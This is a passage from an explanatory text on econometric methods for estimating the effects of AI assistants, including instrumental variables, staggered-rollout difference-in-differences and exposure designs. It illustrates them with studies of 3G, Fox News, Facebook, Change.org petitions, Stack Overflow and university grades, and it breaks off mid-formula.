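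A researcher would therefore have to decide what counts as use. The offer is a better instrument for having the paid plan than for using AI at all, because it may greatly change how many people have the plan but barely change how many use any assistant. Dividing the offer's effect on people's behavior by the second, much smaller change would attribute everything the paid plan does for existing users to the few who start because of the offer.

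The offers also come with other benefits. Google's student plan includes a large amount of cloud storage. Verizon announced its offer of six months of Google AI Pro together with family features, call filtering and a month of security software (McNeal, 2026, *Verizon customers just got a free Google AI Pro perk*). None of these extras seems likely to make anyone lonelier, though a family app could plausibly change how often parents and children contact each other.

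Eligibility is harder to use because people choose their mobile network, and students differ from everyone else. Comparing Jio and Airtel customers would also mean comparing one assistant with another, rather than with no assistant. Where a company sets a threshold, as GitHub does for free access to its coding assistant, researchers can compare people just above and below it.

Malta's offer of free AI assistants is hard to use as a natural experiment because people must first complete a course. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) reports that citizens and residents can have ChatGPT Plus free for a year after completing a course on AI designed by the University of Malta. The course may itself change how people work or how much they trust AI, even if they never open ChatGPT. Thian's *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium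 AI access* adds that people can choose Microsoft 365 Copilot instead. Since the offer is open to the whole country, the only comparison within Malta is between people who finished the course and people who didn't, which brings back selection bias.

### Looking for other routes

Researchers can't observe an instrument's direct effect separately from its effect through use, but they can look where only the direct effect should appear, such as in data from before the assistant existed. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so if mobile coverage was associated with greater loneliness in 2019, ChatGPT was not the reason. This test can detect effects of coverage through social media as it was then, but it will miss any route that opened later, such as a new video app that spread at the same time as ChatGPT.

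The test also has to be precise. Suppose the estimated relationship before 2022 is zero, with a confidence interval from −1 to +1 percentage points. With a first stage of 5 points, that interval still allows a bias of up to 20 points in either direction. A researcher should report, along with the null result, the largest direct effect that the test could have missed, divided by the first stage.

Another check uses outcomes that the treatment couldn't affect. Guriev and colleagues looked at confidence in the local police, whose work people can judge without the internet, and found that 3G had no effect on it. They also tested 2G, the older network that carried calls and texts but hardly any web browsing. If phones themselves were turning people against their governments, 2G should also have reduced approval. If anything, approval was higher where 2G had spread.

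These checks worked for 3G because it offered something that 2G and everyday observation did not. It is much harder to name an outcome that a general-purpose assistant couldn't affect, since people use assistants for work, health, schooling and company. The outcome must also be one that the suspected route would change. For example, if coverage might also bring social media, finding that coverage doesn't affect people's height wouldn't help rule out social media's influence. Time spent with friends would be a much better test, but an assistant might affect that too.

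A third option is to study places that have the instrument but not the treatment. 3G increased internet access at home both in countries that censor the internet and in countries that don't, but it lowered approval of governments only where the internet was free. This is strong evidence that the effect came from what people saw online rather than from masts and phones alone. An equivalent test for assistants would need a place that blocks them but not social media or video. Such a place may be hard to find, because governments that block ChatGPT often restrict foreign social media too, and people there may have a domestic assistant.

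### Allowing for a direct effect

A researcher who can't show that the direct effect is zero should more honestly assume that it lies within some range. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) sets out methods for doing this. In the simplest, the researcher chooses the smallest and largest plausible direct effects, subtracts each value in that range from the instrument's total effect, and recalculates the estimate each time. The final interval covers all the estimates and their sampling error.

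Suppose coverage raises loneliness by 0.6 points and AI use by 5 percentage points, which gives an ordinary estimate of 12 points. If the direct effect could be anything from 0 to 0.5 points, the effect of use lies between 2 and 12 points before allowing for sampling error. If the direct effect could be as large as 0.6, the lower end falls to zero, so a reader who thinks social media could account for all 0.6 points has no reason to believe that the assistant matters. The method can't determine which range is right. Two researchers with different views of social media will reach different conclusions from the same data, but they can see that they disagree about how large the direct effect could be.

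Researchers can sometimes replace part of the guesswork with evidence. van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018) propose measuring the direct effect in a group where the instrument doesn't change use, then putting that estimate into the method of Conley and colleagues. Suppose a region with no access to assistants did exist, and coverage there raised loneliness by 0.4 points, with a margin of error of 0.2. Subtracting this from the total of 0.6 leaves 0.2 points due to the assistant, which would mean that using it raises loneliness by 4 points. Allowing only for error in the direct effect, the range is 0 to 8 points. The calculation assumes that coverage would have the same direct effect in both regions, which nobody can check where people do have assistants.

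A large gap between the instrumental and ordinary estimates is a reason to do this kind of calculation. In the poorer half of countries, Guriev and colleagues' lightning estimate was about 2.5 times the ordinary estimate, which followed regions as 3G arrived. They suggest that errors in the coverage maps may have made the ordinary estimate too small, and that people in regions where lightning slowed 3G's arrival may have been less well informed and so easier to influence.

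Both are reasonable, but the lightning estimate is hard to accept at face value. If each connected phone influenced only one person, the estimate would mean that 3G persuaded 115% of the people it could have persuaded. Guriev and colleagues conclude that the news must have spread from each phone to several people. That probably happened to some extent, but a small direct effect of lightning, magnified by the first stage, would also make the estimate too large.

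### The trouble with rainfall

An instrument can also lose credibility because researchers find new uses for it. Rain is the best-known example. Economists have used it as an instrument for farm income because it damages or improves harvests, and others have used it for attendance at protests because it keeps people indoors. Suppose one researcher uses rain to estimate how income affects political violence, and another shows that rain reduces protests. If protests can turn violent, rain can affect violence without changing income, so stronger evidence that rain reduces protests is more reason to doubt the first researcher's estimate.

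*Piranhas in the rain* (2020) discusses an early version of a paper by the political scientist Jonathan Mellon, which counted 137 potential violations of the exclusion restriction in studies that used weather as an instrument. A later version drew on more than 150 papers, according to *It may be time to reconsider weather variables as instruments* (2022). Mellon proposes that before using an instrument, researchers search the literature for everything else it is known to affect and ask whether any of those things could affect the outcome.

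Some studies using rain may still be right despite the long list of routes, because some of the effects may be tiny, some may not reach the outcome in question, and controls may remove others. The bias still depends on their combined size divided by the first stage. But researchers who use a popular instrument can no longer assume by default that the exclusion restriction holds, because their colleagues have published evidence against it.

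Lightning is starting to have the same problem. Manacorda and Tesei (2016) used it in *Liberation technology* to predict mobile phone coverage in Africa, and found that phones helped people organise protests during economic downturns. Guriev and colleagues later applied it to 3G. A researcher who now used lightning to study AI and political attitudes would have to explain why the result wasn't caused by protests or by 3G's effect on trust in government. Language has a similar problem, because Fergusson and Molina have shown that Facebook's release in a language increased protests among its speakers.

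Mellon quotes the economist Scott Cunningham as saying that a good instrument should have a "certain ridiculousness", meaning that its link to the outcome looks absurd until someone explains the treatment that connects them. An effect of mobile coverage on loneliness would not be surprising, with or without AI. It would be much stranger if people's loneliness depended on whether their phone got a software update in March or in May. If it did, and the update had added only an assistant, the assistant would be the obvious explanation.

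## What can be learned when an assistant reaches some places before others?

Companies often release a new feature in some countries months before others, which economists call a staggered rollout. If the order is unrelated to how people were going to behave anyway, researchers can compare places that have the assistant with places that don't have it yet. Economists usually do this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group.

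Suppose office workers in country A ask colleagues for help 10 times a week, and those in country B ask 8 times. Country A then gets an assistant, and the figure falls to 7 in both countries. Comparing the two countries afterwards would suggest that the assistant had no effect, and comparing A with its own past would suggest that it cut requests by 3 a week. But requests also fell by 1 in B, which had no assistant, so the difference-in-differences estimate is −3 − (−1) = −2 requests a week.

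The countries don't have to start out alike, because subtracting each one's own past removes any fixed difference between them. But they do have to be heading the same way:

*estimate = effect on the treated group + difference in underlying trends*

Parallel trends is the assumption that the last term is zero, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. If requests in A would have fallen by 2 anyway, perhaps because more people there started working from home, the assistant's real effect is only −1.

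To test the assumption of parallel trends, researchers check whether the groups moved together before the release. This is useful evidence, but groups that moved together for years can still diverge in the month of the release for unrelated reasons. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale. If requests fall by 20% in two places, from 10 to 8 in one and from 5 to 4 in the other, the trends are parallel in percentages but not in numbers of requests. Researchers can also calculate how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn their result.

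### Fox News, town by town

Martin and Yurukoglu used channel numbers because Fox News was already available almost everywhere, which had not been true a few years earlier. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan matched election results with cable line-ups for 9,256 American towns. Fox News launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies had added it in about 20% of these towns.

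The simplest comparison gives a strange answer. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose from 47.9% to 53.8% in towns that got Fox News, and from 46.7% to 53.8% in towns that didn't. That is a difference-in-differences of −1.2 percentage points, as if a conservative channel had turned people against the Republicans. The estimate changed sign as DellaVigna and Kaplan weighted towns by their number of voters and compared more similar towns:

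| What the comparison holds constant | Effect on Republican share (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but larger towns count for more | −0.25 |
| Demographics | +0.27 |
| Demographics and size of cable system | +0.80 |
| The same, within a congressional district | +0.42 |
| The same, within a county | +0.69 |

Only the last three are statistically significant. Towns with Fox News were more urban and had larger cable systems, with an average of 45 channels against 25 in towns without it. The table suggests that such places were moving towards the Republicans more slowly for reasons other than Fox News. Trends were not parallel across all towns, but may have been among neighbouring towns with similar cable systems.

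An estimate that changes sign when researchers add controls needs good supporting evidence. DellaVigna and Kaplan first examined what predicted which towns got Fox News. Among towns with similar demographics, Republican ones were more likely to have it. The link disappeared when they compared towns in the same congressional district with similar cable systems. Much of the remaining variation came from contracts between Fox and the cable companies. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered Fox News in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia signed late and offered it in 7.5%.

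They also checked whether the towns that got Fox News were already moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed. They found no significant difference in how votes changed from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996. But these tests covered fewer than half the towns, and the margin of error for 1988 to 1992 is wide enough to include a difference as large as the 0.42-point effect. A more precise test used towns that got the channel only after the 2000 election. Between 1996 and 2000, their votes shifted by almost exactly the same amount as in comparable towns without it, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

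An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It weighted villages and cities equally, left out four states, and included 546 towns where the channel reached only part of the town or the voting data looked wrong. DellaVigna and Kaplan have sensible reasons for changing all three, but choices researchers make after seeing a first result deserve a little less trust than choices they commit to in advance.

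### Facebook, college by college

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges before opening to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, found the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges and combined them with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at other colleges.

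Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The effect on mental health was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job, and it was larger for students who had Facebook for longer.

Colleges did not get Facebook in random order, so students at the early ones may have been different. Difference-in-differences removes the problem if those students were always more anxious, but not if they were becoming more anxious faster. Braghieri and colleagues therefore allowed each group of colleges that got Facebook around the same time to have its own straight-line trend. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey round, who had had access for different lengths of time. That comparison doesn't require different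 colleges to have parallel trends, and it supported the main result.

This case was unusually favourable because students joined quickly once Facebook reached their college, which made the first stage large, and students elsewhere had very few close substitutes while they waited. Because whole colleges got Facebook at once, the estimate also includes the effects students had on one another by using it. The estimate applies to students and an early version of Facebook, and it relies on students' own reports of their health.

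### When early groups make bad controls

Fox News and Facebook reached different places at different times. For years, economists usually analysed such releases with a single regression:

*Y<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> + βD<sub>it</sub> + error*

Here α is the usual level in place *i*, λ is the effect of period *t* shared by all places, and D is 1 once the place has the treatment and 0 before. β is the standard difference-in-differences estimate when there are only two periods and one release date. If there are several release dates, β can be badly wrong even when trends are parallel.

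Suppose an assistant reaches an early group in period 2 and a late group in period 3. Its effect is 1 at first and grows to 3 as people learn to use it. Without the assistant, nothing would have changed for anyone, so the outcomes are:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late group | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between periods 1 and 2, the early group's outcome rises by 1, while the late group, still without the assistant, stays at 0. The estimate is 1 − 0 = 1, which is right. Between periods 2 and 3, the late group gets the assistant and its outcome rises by 1. The regression uses the early group as the control because its access doesn't change. But the early group's outcome rises by 2 as the assistant's effect grows, so the estimate is 1 − 2 = −1.

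In this example the regression gives the two comparisons equal weight, so β is zero. Yet the assistant had a positive effect on every group in every period after it arrived, averaging 1.67.

The regression would have been right if the effect had stayed at 1, because the early group would then have stopped changing after period 2. Its estimate is wrong when effects grow or fade over time. Either is likely with AI assistants, since people take time to learn what an assistant is good for, and some lose interest.

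### How newer methods avoid the problem

Callaway and Sant'Anna, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), estimate a separate effect for each group and date. For the group that gets the assistant in period *g*, the effect in a later period *t* is:

*ATT(g, t) = change in group g from period g − 1 to t − change over the same time in groups still without the assistant*

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. A group that already has the assistant never serves as a control. Suppose the example includes a third group that is still waiting in period 3 and whose outcome stays at 0. The early group's effect in period 3 is then 3 − 0 = 3, and the late group's is 1 − 0 = 1. The researcher can average the estimates by time since release, which shows an effect of 1 at first and 3 a period later. The researcher can also compute the average over time that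 economists often want, but now decides how much weight each group gets.

Without that third group, everyone has the assistant in period 3, and the method gives no estimate for that period. This matters because long-term effects are often the most interesting, and a company rarely makes anyone wait long for the assistant. The separate estimates also use less data than one big regression, so they are less precise.

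In a related approach, researchers fit a model only to places and periods without the treatment, use the model to predict what the treated places would have done without it, and subtract that prediction from what they did. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) compares this approach with Callaway and Sant'Anna's. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) extends the idea to treatments that vary in strength or that some people later lose, which could help in studying an assistant whose message limits go up and down. Braghieri and colleagues checked their Facebook results with several of the newer methods, and the results held.

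All these methods still require parallel trends. They also require that people not react before the assistant arrives, an assumption that *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates* (2024) sets out alongside Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. If workers put off their reports in May because they know an assistant is coming in June, May is no longer a fair baseline.

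### AI petitions on Change.org

Change.org is a website where people write petitions that others can sign and comment on. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada all had the tool from the start of October, but Australians didn't get it until late December. According to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), two Change.org employees told the researchers that the delay was due to internal logistics.

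The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. Their main analysis covers English-language petitions from the four countries and compares the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing the tool with the 11 weeks when only Australia was still waiting for it. They registered the analysis in advance, except for the part on similarity. The three treated countries got full access on the same date, so no country treated earlier serves as a control for one treated later.

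| Measure | Before | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (49%) |
| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades (19%) |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 (23%) |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points |
| Petitions with at least 10 signatures | 39% | −5.3 points |

Corpus and colleagues used a language model to turn each petition into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. They then scored the similarity of every pair of petitions from the same country and week on a scale from −1 to 1. Petitions written with access to the tool were longer, used more varied words and resembled one another more.

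They did not attract more support. The 95% confidence interval for comments runs from −6.4 to +1.3 points, so the tool may have made no difference or done some harm, but a large improvement is unlikely. The fall in signatures is statistically significant in the main analysis, but the researchers found no clear change when they controlled for characteristics such as the share of new users. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the tool didn't help than that it did harm.

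These are intention-to-treat effects, because Corpus and colleagues know who could use the tool but not who did. In the last full week before Australia got access, a classifier they trained to recognise the tool's writing flagged 67.9% of petitions in the treated countries and 27.7% in Australia. The gap of 40 points is a rough first stage, meaning an estimate of how much access increased AI use. If access affected petitions only through AI use, the effect of using AI on the share with comments or signatures would be about two and a half times the effect of access.

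The lack of improvement is surprising because raters found the petitions more persuasive. Fourteen graduate students scored a sample of 417, and the average rose from 2.5 out of 5 before the tool was introduced to 3.1 afterward. This comparison has no control group, so ChatGPT's spread may account for some of the rise. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may be polished but lack local detail, that readers may distrust writing that sounds like AI, or that people may put less effort into sharing a petition they didn't really write. The last explanation is plausible because petitions get most of their signatures from people who find them through friends, social media or the news, but the study doesn't establish which one is right.

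The tool could also have attracted less skilled writers, which would hide an improvement in each person's petitions. Corpus and colleagues couldn't test this with difference-in-differences because the number of writers had followed different trends in different countries. Instead, they statistically forecast how many people would have written petitions without the tool, and the actual number was close to the forecast.

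They also followed 4,611 people who wrote at least two petitions. Those who had access only for their second petition wrote 39% more the second time, compared with about 6% more for people who had access both times or neither time. This supports the result on length, but the evidence on comments is weaker. The odds of getting a comment fell by 25% among people who gained access between petitions, and by 17% among people who never had it. The difference between these falls is small enough to be due to chance, but Corpus and colleagues see a sign that access was associated with worse results, because only the first fall is statistically significant.

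### How far can one control country be trusted?

With Australia as the only control, anything else that happened only there could look like an effect of the tool. For example, Australians voted in a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the comparison. If the campaign made Australians keener to sign petitions, the tool would look worse than it was. Australia also had only about 200 petitions a week, so the share with a comment or 10 signatures moves by several percentage points from week to week by chance.

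As a check, Corpus and colleagues built a substitute for each treated country from a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India, which all got the tool late, and found similar effects. This is somewhat reassuring, although neither New Zealand nor India had followed parallel trends on its own. The share of petitions about government and politics also didn't change in the treated countries relative to Australia, which makes the referendum a less likely explanation.

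The best evidence comes from Australia's later access to the tool. Before the release, fewer than 1% of petition titles in any of the four countries contained the word "implement". The share jumped to 4% or 5% in the United States, Britain and Canada in October, and in Australia around December. An unrelated event in Australia is very unlikely to have caused the same jump just when the tool arrived there. The gap in writing style between Australia and the other countries also closed. This is evidence that the tool changed the text of petitions, but there is no equally clear reversal for comments and signatures.

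Having one control country also makes the uncertainty of the estimates hard to measure. The main analysis groups weeks by month, to allow for events that affect every country at once. But Change.org decided country by country who got the tool, which is a reason to group by country. With that grouping, the effect on length is still clearly positive, at 39 to 68 words, but the interval for comments widens to between −8.3 and +3.3 points, and the interval for signatures to between −11.6 and +1.0. Corpus and colleagues warn that calculations based on four countries are unreliable. Even so, the wider intervals better reflect how hard it is to estimate small effects with one control country.

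Another weak point is the 26 weeks between April and September 2023, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users. Corpus and colleagues left those weeks out because they don't know which users had the tool or how many, and because the company kept changing its instructions to the model. The analysis therefore compares late 2023 with a period that ended six months earlier, and anything else that changed the difference between the countries during the gap would be counted as an effect of the tool. They repeated the analysis on data from a year earlier, with the same gap and a pretend release in October 2022, and found no significant effects. This makes seasonal differences an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out something particular to 2023.

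Losing those weeks is unfortunate, because companies testing a new feature normally choose at random which users see it. With Change.org's records, researchers could probably measure the tool's effect on each person's petitions better than with any comparison between countries.

ChatGPT was also available in all four countries throughout. The classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so some of the 27.7% flagged in Australia were false positives. If it recognises ChatGPT's writing as well as the tool's, about a fifth of Australian petitions were AI-written. Corpus and colleagues expect people to have used ChatGPT at similar rates in all four countries, and they found similar levels of detected AI use before the tool arrived. If so, ChatGPT doesn't bias the estimated effect of access to the tool.

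When a website adds a built-in AI tool, the estimate compares it with a website that lacks the tool but whose visitors can still open ChatGPT in another tab. It therefore measures the effect of adding the tool rather than the effect of having AI at all. Some of the tool's users will have switched from ChatGPT, as with a Gemini button on a phone. Most future rollouts will have the same problem, because few places that get a new AI feature will have had no access to AI before.

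### When people choose their own date

People also start using AI at different times, and Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied this variation in the same way in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*. They used data from Comscore, a company that records what volunteers do online, and found 2,041 households that started using an AI chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. A household counted as an adopter once it had used a chatbot in each of three consecutive weeks. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to compare households that had adopted with those that would do so later.

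From about 20 weeks after adopting, households made 7.1 fewer searches a week (21.7%) on search engines such as Google. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from almost no change to 14 fewer searches. Visits to websites outside the 500 most popular fell by about 26%, but this result is significant only at the 10% level.

The method avoids using early adopters as controls for late ones, but it can't correct for the reasons people adopted when they did. Change.org's logistics determined when Australians got the petition tool, whereas each household in the Comscore data decided for itself. Leaving out people who never adopted helps because they differed greatly from adopters, who made 33 searches a week before adopting, compared with 8 in the wider panel. But even without ChatGPT, the behavior of someone who started using it in February might still have changed differently over the year from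 that of someone who started in October.

A student might begin a demanding course in January, search the web constantly, and start using ChatGPT in February to keep up. When the course ends in June, the searching stops. Someone with a steady office job, who searches at the same rate all year, starts using ChatGPT in October. Comparing the two would show the student's searches falling about 20 weeks after adoption, even if ChatGPT had no effect on either person. The parallel trends assumption fails because the course that led the student to adopt ChatGPT also made their searches rise and later fall.

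Padilla and colleagues argue that something like this is unlikely, because most hidden causes would show up straight away rather than five months later. We would expect a gradual change if people need time to learn to use a chatbot instead of a search engine, but a university term or a work project can last that long too. Searches also rose by 18 a week in the first three weeks of chatbot use, an increase of more than half the usual number. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to their definition of adoption, which requires people to be at their computers for three weeks running. The rise is also consistent with people adopting chatbots at busy times.

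To allow for busy periods, they controlled for visits to email, shopping and news sites, which chatbots of the time could hardly replace. They report that adoption didn't affect these visits, but their estimate is too imprecise to show that people were as active online as before. From week 20 onwards, the estimate is a fall of 778 page requests a week, which is more than the average of 649 before adoption, but the margin of error is so large that the true change could be zero.

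The kinds of search that fell don't settle the question either. Chatbots in 2023 rarely gave links, so they couldn't replace a search for the name of a website such as Reddit. Padilla and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in searches phrased as questions but not in searches for a website's name. However, the estimated falls are similar, at 33% for questions and 30% for names, though the estimate for names is less precise and may be wrong. If both fell by about a third, people were probably just searching less in general.

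In another check, the researchers shuffled the adoption dates at random among the households and found no effect. This shows that the method itself doesn't create an apparent fall in searches. The check can't detect the student's problem, because shuffling the dates removes the connection between when people adopt and what else is happening in their lives.

The result may still be right, since people who can get an answer from a chatbot have an obvious reason to search less. But a range of dates is a natural experiment only if someone or something else set the dates for reasons unrelated to what people were about to do. A delay caused by logistics comes closest to meeting this condition. The order in which cable companies signed with Fox needs more checking, and dates that people pick themselves need the most checking.

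In April 2023 Microsoft dropped the waiting list for its Bing chatbot, and the number of new adopters in the Comscore data jumped that week. People who joined then were responding at least partly to Microsoft's decision rather than to something in their own lives. But Microsoft opened the chatbot to everyone at once, so there was no group still waiting for access to compare them with.

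## What can be learned when everyone gets the assistant at once?

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world on 30 November 2022, so no group of countries had to wait for it as Australia did for Change.org's petition tool. Researchers can instead compare people ChatGPT could help a lot with people it could help only a little. For example, programmers could ask it to fix their code from the first day, while research mathematicians got much less out of it. If programmers' behaviour then changed more than mathematicians' did, ChatGPT may be the reason.

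Each group *i* gets an exposure score E, from 0 if ChatGPT couldn't help with any of what the group does to 1 if it could help with all of it. The regression is:

*Y<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> + β(E<sub>i</sub> × Post<sub>t</sub>) + error*

Post is 1 after the launch and 0 before, and α and λ mean the same as in a staggered rollout. β is how much more the outcome changed in a fully exposed group than in an unexposed one. If every group's exposure is either 0 or 1, this is ordinary difference-in-differences.

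The design assumes that nothing else affected the more exposed groups at the same time. That is much harder to defend here than in a staggered rollout, because there is no second release date to check against, and a single coinciding event can make the estimate misleading. For example, many technology companies laid off staff in the winter of 2022–23, which could also have changed what programmers did online.

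The estimate also leaves out any effect ChatGPT had on everyone. If ChatGPT saves programmers 5 hours a week and mathematicians 2, the comparison gives 3, and no amount of data will recover the other 2. ChatGPT could therefore have a large effect on both groups even if the comparison finds no difference between them.

### Stack Overflow

Programmers ask and answer each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares its weekly posts with those on four similar sites. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, a subject in which the free version of ChatGPT scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.

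Over the six months after the launch, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites (16% in the preprint). The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. After the launch, they fell by about 20,000 in half a year, from 60,000 to 40,000.

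The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 24% for the average fall. Even this interval may be too narrow because only one site was exposed, which causes the same problems as having Australia as the only control.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound because the comparison sites probably lost posts to ChatGPT too. Some Russian and Chinese programmers reached it through private networks, and some mathematicians presumably found it useful. This reasoning is sound as long as nothing else was reducing posts on Stack Overflow. The result held when the researchers gave each site its own trend, based on how it had grown or shrunk since 2018. It also held without the Russian and Chinese sites, which is reassuring because Russia's invasion of Ukraine during the comparison period could have affected posting.

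Neither check accounts for the layoffs. Comparing programming languages within Stack Overflow helps more. Posts fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, which were the most common in ChatGPT's training data. Layoffs would produce the same pattern only if they affected people who use popular languages more than others.

ChatGPT seems to have replaced more than beginners' questions. Posts by people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before fell by about 22%, compared with 8% for first-time posters, and the votes that posts received hardly changed. Burtch and colleagues compared each period with earlier years instead of with other sites. They found a similar overall fall, but a sharp drop among new users. Nobody has yet explained why the findings on new users differ.

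By May 2024, Stack Overflow was down to about 30,000 posts a week. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their estimate to that date, because by then models had become much better at mathematics and good ones were available in Russia and China. As assistants improve, groups that were unexposed at first become exposed and can no longer serve as a comparison.

### Households and their browsing in 2021

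*The Household Impact of Generative AI* gives each household an exposure score, using browsing records from Comscore, whose data Padilla and colleagues also used. A language model listed five main activities for each website and judged whether ChatGPT could do or help with each one. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored five out of five, while Facebook and Netflix scored zero. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites scoring four or five. This share averaged about 11%.

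The researchers used browsing from 2021 because later events can't have affected it. Someone who loses a job in 2023 may start writing cover letters with ChatGPT and also spend more time online, but the job loss can't change what that person browsed in 2021.

The study followed 42,886 households from 2022 to 2024. It compared households of the same income, age and metropolitan area that had visited similar categories of website. A household one standard deviation more exposed was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, when 16% of households had used it. It also increased its time on leisure sites by about 4% more than other households did. Time on productive sites, such as those for studying, shopping or finding a job, did not change.

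With exposure as the instrument, starting to use ChatGPT multiplies a household's leisure browsing by an estimated factor of about 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to more than 18. An increase from one hour of leisure browsing a day to four and a half would be remarkable, and there are several reasons to think the estimate is too high.

The records cover only home computers, and the study counts only ChatGPT. If exposed households also started using another chatbot or ChatGPT on their phones, exposure raised AI use by more than 2.5 points and the researchers divided by too small a number. Exposure may also have led people who would have used ChatGPT anyway to use it more.

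Exposure might also affect leisure directly. Many of the most exposed sites are for schoolwork, and teenagers who studied online in 2021 may have had more time for games by 2024. If this raised leisure browsing by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure, correcting for it would cut the estimate from 4.5 times to about 3. A large effect of this kind seems unlikely, because more and less exposed households followed similar trends during 2022, and the gap in leisure opened mainly in 2024, when ChatGPT use was rising fastest. However, four quarters is a short time to check trends.

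The 4% difference is therefore much easier to believe than the 4.5-fold increase. The researchers also use a model of how households divide their time to infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. That calculation relies on the larger estimates, so it is at least as uncertain as they are.

Padilla and colleagues found that people may have been less active online after adopting a chatbot, though their estimates were imprecise. In this study, total browsing time rose. The two studies' results match more closely for search engines, which took up a smaller share of browsing among households that started using ChatGPT.

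### University grades and the pandemic

Students can get ChatGPT to write a take-home essay but not to sit a supervised exam. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*. They scored 1,391 courses at an American university by the share of the 2019 final grade that came from unsupervised work, and compared about 1.2 million grades from autumn 2016 to autumn 2025.

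The pandemic complicates the comparison because it came between the ordinary years and ChatGPT's release. Teaching moved online, and instructors replaced exams with take-home work and graded more leniently. Relative to grades in unexposed courses, grades in fully exposed courses were 0.060 points lower in 2020–2022 than in 2016–2019, on a scale where an A is worth 4. From 2023, they were 0.010 points higher than in 2016–2019.

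The effect of ChatGPT depends on where grades would have been from 2023 without it. If the pandemic's effect had worn off completely, exposed courses would have returned to their old position, and ChatGPT raised grades by 0.010 points. If all of it had persisted, exposed courses would still have been 0.060 lower, and ChatGPT raised grades by 0.071 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Writing λ for the share that persisted:

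*effect of ChatGPT ≈ 0.010 + 0.060λ*

Only the estimate at λ = 1 is statistically significant. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues report both ends of the range and don't choose between them, partly because students who arrived in 2022 had spent much of high school in the pandemic. But their term-by-term estimates seem to support the smaller figure, because the gap between exposed and unexposed courses was −0.160 in early 2020 and had closed by 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected it.

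Both estimates are small next to the 0.3 points between a B and a B+. But steady grades don't show that students were doing their own work, because an instructor who grades on a curve, or sets harder assignments because of ChatGPT, will give similar grades whether or not students use it.

Chirikov (2026) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, a study of more than 500,000 grades at another large research university. After the assistant's launch, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with more writing and coding. According to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades and the effect points to outsourced work*, grades for oral presentations, where AI is less useful, didn't change. This makes it less likely that instructors had simply become more generous.

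The two studies' estimates differ less than their conclusions suggest. Chirikov's estimate for average grades is 0.12 points, and the difference between that and either of Zumel Dumlao and colleagues' estimates could be due to chance. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues don't attribute the later rise in A grades to ChatGPT because the share of A grades in exposed courses at their university had been climbing since 2016.

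### How far would parallel trends have to fail?

Similar trends before the launch are weaker evidence than they seem. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues calculate that if grades in exposed courses had been rising by 0.013 points a term, their tests would have had only a 50% chance of detecting it. That drift would have added an average of about 0.12 points to grades in the years after the launch, as much as Chirikov's whole estimate.

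In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2023) propose asking how far trends would have to diverge before a result disappears. Let b be the measured gap between the groups in period *t*, relative to the gap just before the launch:

*b<sub>t</sub> = τ<sub>t</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub>*

Here τ is the effect of the assistant and δ is the difference in underlying trends. Before the launch τ is zero, so the measured gap reveals δ, apart from sampling error. After the launch the two are mixed together. Rambachan and Roth limit how much δ can change from one period to the next after the launch:

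*|δ<sub>t+1</sub> − δ<sub>t</sub>| ≤ M × the largest such change before the launch*

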